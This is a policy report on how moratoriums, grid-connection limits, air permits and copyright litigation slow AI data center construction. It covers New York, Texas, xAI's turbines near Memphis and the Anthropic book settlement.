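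In September, the commission published a draft plan for the environmental review. Environmental groups objected that the plan focused on how data centers connect to the grid and largely left out electricity bills, air pollution, water and noise. readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), a statement from these groups, also complained that the public had no hearings and at first only 30 days to comment. The commission added two weeks, which moved the deadline to the day after the November election. New York City filed comments with similar criticisms.

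These groups want a slower review partly because finishing it ends the pause. Eric Weltman of Food & Water Watch warned that Hochul was hurrying through a "shoddy analysis that would end the moratorium". The groups cite New York's review of fracking, a method of extracting gas by fracturing rock, as a precedent. That review began in 2008 and ended with the state announcing a ban in December 2014. A data center review of similar length would delay construction far longer than the year planned in the order. Roger Downs of the Sierra Club has said a proper review could lead to "necessary prohibitions".

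The source of the electricity is also in dispute. At the commission's technical conference on October 28, presenters assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035–2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, filed a motion on November 16 for a second conference on renewable power. If the commission grants it, the review could take longer. The Department of Public Service is due to publish its proposals on connecting large users by February 12, 2027, and Hochul plans to take the tax and cost proposals to the legislature's 2027 session, which runs from January to June.

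### Objections from business and labor

Business groups opposed both measures. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State wrote that the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates" would do serious economic damage (Inside Climate News, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). After Hochul signed the order, business groups said the narrower pause could hurt the state too (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

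Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, objected to the bill's 12-month freeze but accepted the rest, including its wage and apprenticeship standards. The union's members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers, and Nadeau said, "We want these jobs." Construction unions may therefore join environmental groups in demanding conditions on data centers but oppose those groups' attempts to stop construction.

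### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine nearly adopted a statewide moratorium before New York did. Its legislature passed LD 307 earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Third Way's *No Free Ride*, a paper from a center-left think tank that favors building data centers on better terms, attributes the veto partly to a $550 million data center project in Jay, a town of about 4,600 people. The town had lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed, and the project promised hundreds of construction jobs and more than 100 permanent ones.

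One project in a small town helped keep the state open to data centers. The legislatures in both states had voted for similar pauses, but the governors decided the outcome. New York's exemption for complete applications may have made Hochul's decision easier, because it spares some of the projects furthest along, whose supporters have the most to lose.

Other states are considering restrictions. Data Center Watch counted 14 legislatures with bills to limit new data centers, and Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) also cites a Texas moratorium of August 3, pending a state audit. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies, told WXXI News in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) that many states were considering whether to pause or end tax breaks for data centers. Unlike a construction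 ban, ending a tax break only makes a site more expensive, so it is more likely to move computing elsewhere than to prevent it.

### Hochul's re-election and the unsigned bill

Hochul made the pause part of the fall campaign. On October 6, the governor discussed it at a farm near East Fishkill with Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pat Ryan, and promised that data centers would go only to "communities that want them". Hochul won another four-year term in November, on the same day voters elsewhere in the country backed dozens of local restrictions.

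Liz Moran of Earthjustice said the result confirmed that Hochul had been right to impose the pause, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). The victory is weak evidence for that, since many issues affect a race for governor. It does suggest that the order did not hurt Hochul much with voters, despite the warnings from business.

Campaigners then turned back to the bill. *Gov Hochul* (2026), an appeal from the climate coalition NY Renews, asked supporters to congratulate the governor and press her to sign the bill before the end of the year. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill on December 2, and that many upstate residents also want Hochul to sign it. If she signed it in December and it took effect at once, its one-year pause would last until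 December 2027, about five months beyond the order's target. The bill would also cover data centers between 20 and 50 megawatts, which can still get state permits under the order.

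## Grid connection limits in Dublin and Texas

Governor Hochul paused data centers in New York by withholding environmental permits, but a data center with every permit also needs electricity. A utility may have to delay connecting it because the local grid has no room, so grid limits slow AI companies even where nobody opposes a project. They also give opponents and politicians a way to intervene, because officials must decide which projects connect first, what developers have to prove and who pays for new power lines.

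Texas is the most important recent case. Its leaders had been trying to attract data centers, but on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for them until the state had audited the projects waiting to connect.

### How a data center connects to the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, treats any site with a peak demand above 75 megawatts as a large user. A developer first applies for a connection of a specific size at a specific site. Under the procedure that ERCOT began replacing in 2026, the area's transmission company then studied each project individually, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026).

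The study must establish whether the grid can serve the site at the proposed connection point. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that the spare capacity there depends on the limits of nearby lines, the availability of transformers and the local grid's ability to keep its voltage steady.

Engineers also have to consider how a data center will respond to a fault on the grid. Many data centers switch to backup power when a fault disturbs the voltage. If they all switch at once, the grid suddenly has much more generation than demand. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing more than 3 gigawatts to disconnect, the largest such event on record. The regional voltage rose before operators brought it back to normal.

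If the study finds too little capacity, the transmission company has to upgrade the network, for instance with a new line or substation. Regulators decide how much of the cost the developer pays, and the developer also posts financial security to show that the project is serious. The last step is energization, when ERCOT allows the site to start drawing power.

This procedure broke down as applications multiplied. ERCOT (2026) explains that each new large project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which led to expensive repeat studies and more delay. By mid-2026, large users had requested more than 438 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for nearly 90% of the requests.

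In June 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new process in which ERCOT studies all eligible projects together and divides the available capacity among them. In the first group, called Batch Zero, many projects with completed studies keep the capacity they were already counting on. Others may receive everything they requested, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. ERCOT plans to take applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027.

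### Physical shortages and political opposition

Opposition adds to a grid delay only if the project would otherwise have connected sooner. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of scarce grid capacity, because the rules for sharing that capacity are political decisions.

Dublin has faced this problem for longer than Texas. Ireland's energy regulator set criteria for new data center connections in 2021, and new connections in the city nearly stopped for some years. A later policy requires sites to have their own generation or storage, so only developers that can afford a power plant or large batteries can build.

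Developers who can't get a grid connection may also build elsewhere. Germany has one of Europe's most congested grids, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite reports that some developers are turning to Belgium because of the backlog. Such a backlog can displace a data center even if nobody opposes it.

Shortages turn into political disputes largely because someone has to pay to fix them. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a line and a substation for a new data center. If the data center pays, household bills don't have to rise. If regulators spread the cost over all customers, households pay for equipment they didn't ask for, and they keep paying even if the developer abandons the project. To prevent this, consumer groups take part in rate cases, where a utility commission decides what each class of customer pays.

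Abbott took up the same complaint in June 2026. According to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), the governor directed the commission to make data centers pay for any new transmission lines they need and to ensure that connecting them lowers household rates. The second requirement is stricter, because a data center has to contribute more than the costs it causes in order to bring other customers' rates down.

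New transmission lines also draw opposition from people who may live far from any data center. Texas plans a network of 765-kilovolt lines across much of the state, including three routes hundreds of miles long. Landowners along the routes complained that the approval process left them too little time to take part. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher, told state lawmakers that lines for data centers should not cross the family's land, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The lines are also meant to serve oil and gas operations that are switching to electricity.

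In a June 2026 poll by the University of Texas at Austin and the Texas Politics Project, 56% of Texas respondents opposed building data centers in their own communities. Among rural respondents, the figure was 62%.

### What Abbott's audit requires

The audit covers the 250 to 300 projects eligible for Batch Zero, which have a combined demand of about 200 gigawatts. Most are data centers, but a few are other large users such as factories. ERCOT can't approve any data center for connection until the audit is finished.

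Part of the audit checks whether a project is real. The developer must show that it controls the site, for example through a lease or purchase agreement, and provide purchase orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes months or years to obtain. It must also have posted $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT staff visit sites that are due to connect soon. A developer that fails these checks or doesn't respond loses its place in Batch Zero.

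A 2025 state law had already let the commission and ERCOT remove unfit projects from the queue on such grounds, and ERCOT had planned spot checks later in the Batch Zero process. Abbott's order moved the checks to the start, which should later save some of the time they take now.

The checks will probably remove speculative projects more than serious ones. At $50,000 per megawatt, a 100-megawatt data center must post $5 million, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The payment might still discourage developers from requesting far more power than they need, which a lawyer for the commission described as its purpose.

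The rest of the audit concerns the complaints residents bring to local hearings. Developers must report their water use and cooling methods, the tax breaks they expect, who owns the facility and how they will limit the effects on neighbors. ERCOT is putting these questions to about 500 developers because this part also covers data centers and cryptocurrency facilities as small as 25 megawatts. Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT published the questions on September 18.

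Abbott used the scarcity of grid connections to get answers about water use and tax breaks, which have no bearing on whether a power line can carry more electricity. Texas had struggled to get these answers in other ways. Only 28 companies responded when the commission surveyed data center operators about water and electricity earlier in 2026. A developer that wants to stay in Batch Zero can't ignore the audit as easily.

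At least 43 companies building data centers publicly supported Abbott's approach within two weeks. They may have seen little point in fighting a governor over a short pause. They could also benefit, since removing weak projects leaves more grid capacity for the others. *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers questioned how much the audits would curb data center growth, partly because of the industry's eagerness.

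Texas has lifted one part of the pause. Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reported on November 18 that the state's environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits. The hold on grid connections is separate, and because Abbott is leaving office, the next governor may decide whether to keep the new conditions.

### How much computing the audit delays

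ERCOT aims to file its audit report with the commission on December 10, 2026, a little over four months after Abbott's order. Projects that still need the Batch Zero study will wait longer. ERCOT had planned to deliver the study's results by April 9, 2027, but Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reported that ERCOT would miss that date and had not set a new one.

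| Step in Batch Zero | Original date | After Abbott's order |
|---|---|---|
| Developers submit technical studies | July 10, 2026 | Completed before the order |
| ERCOT tells developers how it has classified their projects | August 7, 2026 | On hold during the audit |
| ERCOT allocates grid capacity | By April 9, 2027 | Later, with no date set as of August |
| Developers post security and prove site control | June 2027 | Probably later |
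| ERCOT publishes its final transmission plan | Fall 2027 | Probably later |

ERCOT originally allowed eight months between classifying the projects and delivering the study. If it classifies them in mid-December and still needs eight months, the results will arrive in August 2027, about four months late. The audit may shorten the study by completing some of the checks in advance, but Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, warned that the state's next legislative session could cause further delay.

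The capacity affected depends heavily on which projects one counts. The queue had grown to about 474 gigawatts by August, but ERCOT and the industry expect many of these projects to fail for lack of money or tenants. Batch Zero accounts for 200 gigawatts. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts, about a quarter of Batch Zero.

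Much of the 49.8 gigawatts would have had to wait anyway. Utility Dive reported that, according to the transmission company Oncor, about 44 gigawatts of projects in its territory alone had qualified for Batch Zero. That is about half the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met before the summer of 2026. No grid could take on so much new demand within a few months, and ERCOT didn't expect to finish its plan for the necessary upgrades until late 2027.

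The clearest delay is to 17 large projects, mostly data centers, that were due to connect later in 2026 and had cleared every step except permission to energize. Together they would use about 6.6 gigawatts after about five years, almost three times the capacity that Tom's Hardware found local bans were holding up nationwide. But if their demand grew evenly over those years, a four-month delay would leave them about 0.44 gigawatts behind schedule at any given time, less than the capacity of one large campus.

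The pause could also slow projects that are far from connecting. The law firm Pillsbury advised developers not to rely on their financing, customer contracts or construction schedules until their projects pass the audit. A lender that withholds money until then could delay construction. A developer with enough cash can keep building, and may lose no time if its site would not have been ready before the audit ended.

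### Why time matters more than the price of power

Developers care about these months because a finished AI data center earns far more than it spends on electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took their hypothetical 100-megawatt site and estimated the share of its value it would lose under various setbacks.

| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
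| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State withdraws its usual tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| Cost of on-site turbines doubles | $168 million |
| Price of natural gas for those turbines doubles | $20 million |

In the model, the site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity and spends less than 5% of that revenue on electricity. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because most of that money still arrives later. The owner still loses what it could have earned by investing the money sooner. An AI developer also goes without computing power it could have used to train better models, and may fall behind its competitors.

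Electricity customers may not slow AI down as much as some people hope. Their main demand is that data centers pay their own way. A regulator could protect households by granting this in full, and the computing would still come online. Even raising a data center's power price by half would cost the owner about as much as a four-month delay, so most developers would accept the higher price to connect half a year earlier.

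Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments offer faster reviews to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. The offer works only if governments can shorten the wait, which a shortage of transformers might prevent.

If revenue from AI computing fell sharply, a delay would cost less and the price of power would matter more. The figures also describe a single medium-sized site whose owner pays in cash, so they are more useful for comparing the importance of delays and prices than for estimating the losses of any actual project in Texas.

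Long delays could also push projects out of the country. The United States ranks second of the ten countries in the model, after the United Arab Emirates. If only American projects were delayed by a year, it would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India too. A pause of a few months is less of a risk for Texas than for the country as a whole, because projects there are built unusually fast. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its campus in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while a typical large American project takes about 24 months from approval and a German one about 42.

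### On-site power and flexible demand

A developer can shorten the wait for a grid connection by requesting less capacity. Batch Zero includes a faster route for sites with their own generation, such as gas turbines or solar panels. ERCOT subtracts the on-site supply from the grid capacity the site needs. A 500-megawatt campus with 300 megawatts of its own generation would need only 200 megawatts of grid capacity, which is much easier to find.

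On-site gas appears to be worth buying even when it is expensive, according to a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In the model, doubling the cost of the turbines reduces the site's value less than a three-month delay does, and doubling the price of gas has little effect. These estimates apply to a site that uses turbines until its grid connection is ready. A developer facing a wait of a year or more has a strong reason to pay for on-site gas in the meantime.

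ERCOT's other route lets customers start using part of the grid's capacity before the transmission company has finished all the upgrades, if they let ERCOT reduce their power when local lines are under strain. If ERCOT cut a 500-megawatt campus to half power for 200 hours a year, the campus would lose slightly more than 1% of its annual computing. If it instead waited a year for an unrestricted connection, it would lose all of that year's computing. ERCOT's route is voluntary, unlike PJM's plan for curtailing large users, which federal regulators mostly rejected.

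Not every data center can cut its power so easily. Mughees and colleagues point out that operators generally can't delay inference, because users expect an answer right away. Training runs keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Operators control their timing and can interrupt them, but doing so leaves expensive chips idle and delays the model. Batteries or on-site generators can cover a short cut without stopping the computing.

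Both routes reduce how much grid limits slow AI companies, but they don't eliminate the delay. Sites that use them still draw some power from the grid, so they still need ERCOT's approval and are still subject to Abbott's audit. A campus that generates all its own power could avoid ERCOT, but it would need many more turbines and air permits to run them. The permit process would give neighbors who object to the pollution another chance to stop the project.

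## Gas turbines at xAI's data centers in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, avoided waiting for the grid by putting gas turbines at two sites around Memphis, Tennessee, and ran them without air permits. Its case tests whether environmental law can slow a company that is willing to build first. xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

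### The first turbines in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and built it in a former appliance factory. By the company's own account, 100,000 AI chips were running 122 days after work began, and it doubled that number in another 92 days. The local grid couldn't supply so much power so quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal group, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs and put their combined capacity at about 421 megawatts. The mayor said that only 15 were in use, but SELC's thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

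The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that it had no authority over portable turbines that stayed on a site for less than a year. SELC replied that the law contained no such exemption for turbines this large. In June 2025, SELC gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP. Two weeks later, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts, on condition that xAI control their pollution.

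The permit covered fewer than half of the turbines SELC had counted. But a new substation had begun supplying 150 megawatts that spring, and xAI already planned to remove many of the temporary units. The dispute may have made xAI install better pollution controls, but there is no sign that any chips went idle.

### The power plant in Southaven

Between August and December 2025, xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Each turbine is about 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. They power Colossus 2, a second data center just across the state line in Memphis. Building the plant in Mississippi gave xAI a different regulator. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality accepted the company's argument that turbines on trailers were temporary mobile units and needed no permit, as Greenberg Traurig's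 *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* explains.

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant of this kind needs a permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The developer must show through modeling that the plant won't cause air pollution to exceed federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP calculates that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It also cites a federal standard that treats a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while operating, even if it sits on a vehicle.

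In January 2026, the EPA revised its standards for gas turbines and rejected the idea that portable ones are exempt from permits, although the same rule set looser pollution limits for temporary units. Drone footage in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* showed turbines still running in Southaven nearly two weeks later. The EPA's separate plan to drop public notice for "minor source" permits would not apply to a plant that exceeds the 250-ton threshold.

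On March 10, 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for a larger plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP (2026) objected that officials had held the hearing on Election Day, nearly three hours from the affected neighborhoods. SELC (2026) appealed the permit in April because the state had not required offsets, which are emission cuts at other polluters to make up for the new plant's emissions. Southaven's county officially meets federal air standards, but SELC argues that Mississippi's rules require offsets wherever smog actually exceeds the limit, as it does in the Memphis area.

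### The NAACP's lawsuit

The new permit did not settle the status of the 27 turbines already running. The NAACP sued over them on April 14, 2026, 60 days after giving xAI formal notice. It asked the federal court to shut the turbines down until xAI obtained permits, require the best pollution controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case was under way.

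xAI's most sympathetic argument is that it followed its regulator's advice. In Hardiman, in *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines*, the company's lawyers point out that the state had signed off on the turbines and that its air rules allowed them. The NAACP's answer is that Mississippi's air plan became enforceable as federal law when the EPA approved it, so citizens can enforce it even when the state does not.

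In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the suit could cut off power to the facility during an energy emergency and hamper the military's use of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). On October 20, Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

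Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the judge held that the NAACP had a right to sue and that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air plan. Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the finding about the turbines undermines the company's main reason for operating without a permit. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

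### What the disputes cost xAI

The table compares each step with what happened to xAI's computing.

| Date | Step | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to mid-2025 | xAI runs turbines in Memphis without a permit | Colossus 1 opens before the grid can supply it |
| July 2025 | Shelby County permits 15 turbines | No known interruption |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs 27 turbines in Southaven | Colossus 2 gets power |
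| January 2026 | EPA rejects the exemption for portable turbines | Turbines still running about two weeks later |
| March 2026 | Mississippi permits 41 turbines | xAI can expand |
| April 2026 | NAACP sues | SpaceX rents out more capacity in May and June |
| October 2026 | Judge lets the suit continue | No known shutdown |

xAI does not appear to have lost a month of computing to any of these steps. In May 2026, weeks after the NAACP sued, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at the two Colossus sites to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The capacity was to ramp up in May and June, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion started by cachecow. SpaceX was also buying more turbines. Particle News' *SpaceX Discloses $2.8 Billion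 Gas-Turbine Buy* reports that about $2 billion of the $2.8 billion was for mobile ones.

Fines alone are unlikely to change the company's behavior. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to about $124,000 per violation per day. If the judge treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, a year of fines would total about $1.2 billion, slightly less than one month of Anthropic's payments. Judges often impose much less.

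Waiting for a permit might have cost xAI more than breaking the rules. Regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete permit application for a major source of air pollution. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs about three times as much as doubling the price of the turbines. A rich developer can therefore save money by starting before it has a permit, even if it later has to pay for pollution controls and fines.

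This bet could still fail if Brown issues an injunction that turns the turbines off before xAI has other power, because some of Colossus 2 would have to stop. xAI might not bear the whole loss, since Morningstar describes the capacity xAI rents out as dormant, and some of the loss could fall on Anthropic. Smaller developers may be more cautious than xAI because their lenders are unlikely to accept the risk that a court will switch off the power.

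So far, xAI's own construction problems seem more likely than the lawsuit to have slowed the company. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reports that Musk replaced several data center leaders after concerns about civil engineering. Its later article, *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, reports that the new team is working very differently from the one that built the first sites in record time.

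### Memphis's 135-day pause

Wittenberg (2026) reports in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* that the Memphis city council took up a data center moratorium after its sponsor, JB Smiley Jr., learned on social media that xAI was already building a fourth data center. After the longer moratorium failed, the council voted on October 20 to halt data center approvals for 135 days while officials review zoning and other rules. If the pause began on the day of the vote, it will end in early March 2027.

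The pause probably has little effect on the computing xAI already has. Hardiman reported in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that Musk's existing local sites are in industrial districts and unlikely to be affected. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said that land use was the only thing the city could control, and that Musk had been able to build because the land was already zoned industrial. The pause could delay an expansion that still needs city approval.

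The city also receives tax revenue from the data centers. Under an agreement described in West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, a quarter of the revenue from Colossus goes to communities within five miles of it. That came to $3.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the council planned to spend the largest share on home repairs and other housing needs.

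Local governments have more power over a site that still needs their approval than over one that is already running. Nashville was much tougher on DC BLOX, a developer that sought approval before building. After the company applied to build a data center near the city's zoo, the council passed a moratorium that stopped the project and agreed to take the land through eminent domain, the government's power to buy property without the owner's consent. A federal judge dismissed the company's lawsuit, though it planned to file a revised version.

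### The environmental groups' letter to Congress

On December 8, 2025, more than 230 groups, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress in a letter to halt the approval and construction of new data centers nationwide until regulations adequately protect communities, the environment and public health. They blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, heavy water use and greenhouse gas emissions. Food & Water Watch, which organized the letter, later campaigned for New York's moratorium.

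This demand would affect computing far more than the NAACP's lawsuit would. xAI could satisfy the NAACP by getting permits and installing pollution controls, and then run as many chips as before. The letter's moratorium would stop all new sites indefinitely, including those with clean power and little need for water. Its supporters argue that site-by-site enforcement comes too late, and the Southaven plant is a good example. Critics reply that a national halt is a poor remedy for harms that vary so much between sites.

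### Air pollution

The strongest complaint in Southaven is about air pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Earthjustice says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Residents have also complained about the plant's noise, and some filed a separate proposed class action over it, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

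But 1,700 tons is the most the turbines could emit in a year, not a measured amount. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines run and how hard. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons a year. That figure may include turbines that xAI added after the NAACP sued.

Air pollution measurements in Memphis were mixed. The city tested the air near Colossus 1 on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In August, Time reported that University of Tennessee researchers using satellite data had found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site since xAI arrived. Peaks can rise much more than the average, and satellites don't measure exactly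 what people breathe at ground level. But the city's two days of testing can't show that the turbines are harmless, either.

Pollution controls greatly reduce turbine emissions. Shelby County's permit allows 15 turbines to emit 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 6 tons each. The NAACP's estimate for Southaven is about 63 tons each. The turbines differ in size and the estimates use different assumptions, but the gap suggests that regulators could remove most of this pollution without reducing xAI's computing.

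### Water

Claims about water are the most likely to be exaggerated, especially at the national level. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 47 million gallons a day. The US Geological Survey estimated that irrigation withdrew 118 billion gallons a day in 2015. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some irrigation water flows back into rivers and aquifers, but data centers clearly use a tiny fraction of the water that farms do.

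A well-known error in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) made data centers' water use look far worse than it is. The book stated that a planned Google data center in Chile could use a thousand times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley traced the figure to a confusion of units, and Hao acknowledged the mistake.

Defenders of the industry can also mislead, by counting only the water used for cooling. The Berkeley researchers estimated that power plants consumed about 211 billion gallons generating electricity for data centers in 2023, 12 times the data centers' direct use. That water is often consumed far from the data center, so it matters little to the host town. A site that cools its chips without evaporating water may need more electricity, which shifts some of the water use to a power plant.

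Data centers can use a large share of a city's water even though their share of national use is small. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers accounted for more than a quarter of the city's water use in 2021. In Memphis, which sits above a large aquifer, the public utility expected Colossus 1 to need about a million gallons a day, only around 1% of what the utility pumps. Local groups worry more about where the water comes from, because heavy pumping near an old coal ash site could draw arsenic toward the drinking water.

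xAI promised to build a plant that would treat wastewater for cooling, which would answer much of that concern. The company fell behind, however, and construction will resume only in January 2027, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*. Residents have good reason to hold xAI to that promise, even though its water use is small compared with the city's.

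### Electricity and carbon emissions

Concern about electricity has better support. The Berkeley researchers estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Much of the 2023 total went to ordinary computing such as websites and video, but AI accounts for most of the expected growth.

Data centers' effect on household bills depends on the region. In PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the independent market monitor attributed to data centers about $9.3 billion of the cost of one annual capacity auction, which customers pay through their bills. Another Berkeley study found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. This can change once a utility runs out of spare capacity and has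 to build more.

The Berkeley researchers estimate that generating electricity for data centers emitted about 61 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2023, roughly 1% of the American total. Data centers are therefore not a leading cause of climate change today, but their share could grow quickly if companies keep choosing gas. A gigawatt of simple gas turbines running all year emits around 5 million tons of carbon dioxide. The same electricity from the grid around Memphis would emit considerably less, because much of it comes from nuclear plants and dams. Filters that remove nitrogen oxides don't remove carbon dioxide, so the climate objection would still apply to a fully permitted plant in Southaven.

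## Copyright lawsuits and the Anthropic book settlement

AI developers need copyrighted text to train their models, and moving a data center away from angry neighbors does not change that. Authors, publishers and news organizations have sued most of the leading AI companies for copying this text. The largest settlement so far requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion over books it downloaded from pirate sites.

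A copyright case could slow AI in several ways. A court could issue an injunction that forbids a company from training on certain works or offering a model trained on them. It could order the company to destroy a dataset or even a model, which the company would have to retrain without the disputed works. Damages would take money that the company might have spent on computing, though it could keep its models. Courts could also decide that developers need licenses, which would make every later model more expensive and allow some owners to refuse.

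In the United States, the outcome of these lawsuits usually depends on fair use, a legal rule that lets people copy copyrighted work without permission for some purposes, such as criticism or research. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying (including whether it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

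### The 2025 ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. According to IP Update, the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and had also bought printed books, removed their bindings and scanned the pages. It wanted a central digital library of "all the books in the world", and it used some of the books it collected for training.

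Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 23, 2025 treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses. According to his summary, reproduced in Sookman (2025), training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic only replaced its printed copies with digital ones and did not distribute them. But Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in its library.

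One reason was that Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again, as passages quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) show. Judge Alsup also wrote that pirating a book that is for sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trains on the copy and discards it at once. He did not need that stricter rule to decide the case.

The ruling left developers able to get the same books legally and cheaply by buying and scanning them. The later settlement covers 482,460 works. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought one of each for less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that does this doesn't need authors' permission, and it loses little time.

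The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup got the training question wrong by glossing over the effect on the market for books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria took that effect more seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence of harm, but Chhabria suggested that a flood of AI-written books could defeat a fair use defense in a better-argued case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge.

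### What Anthropic had to pay and delete

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. American law usually sets minimum damages of $750 per work and allows up to $150,000 for willful infringement. For the 482,460 works in the settlement, damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion from investors, so an award near the maximum could have ruined it. The authors risked getting nothing if they lost at trial or on appeal.

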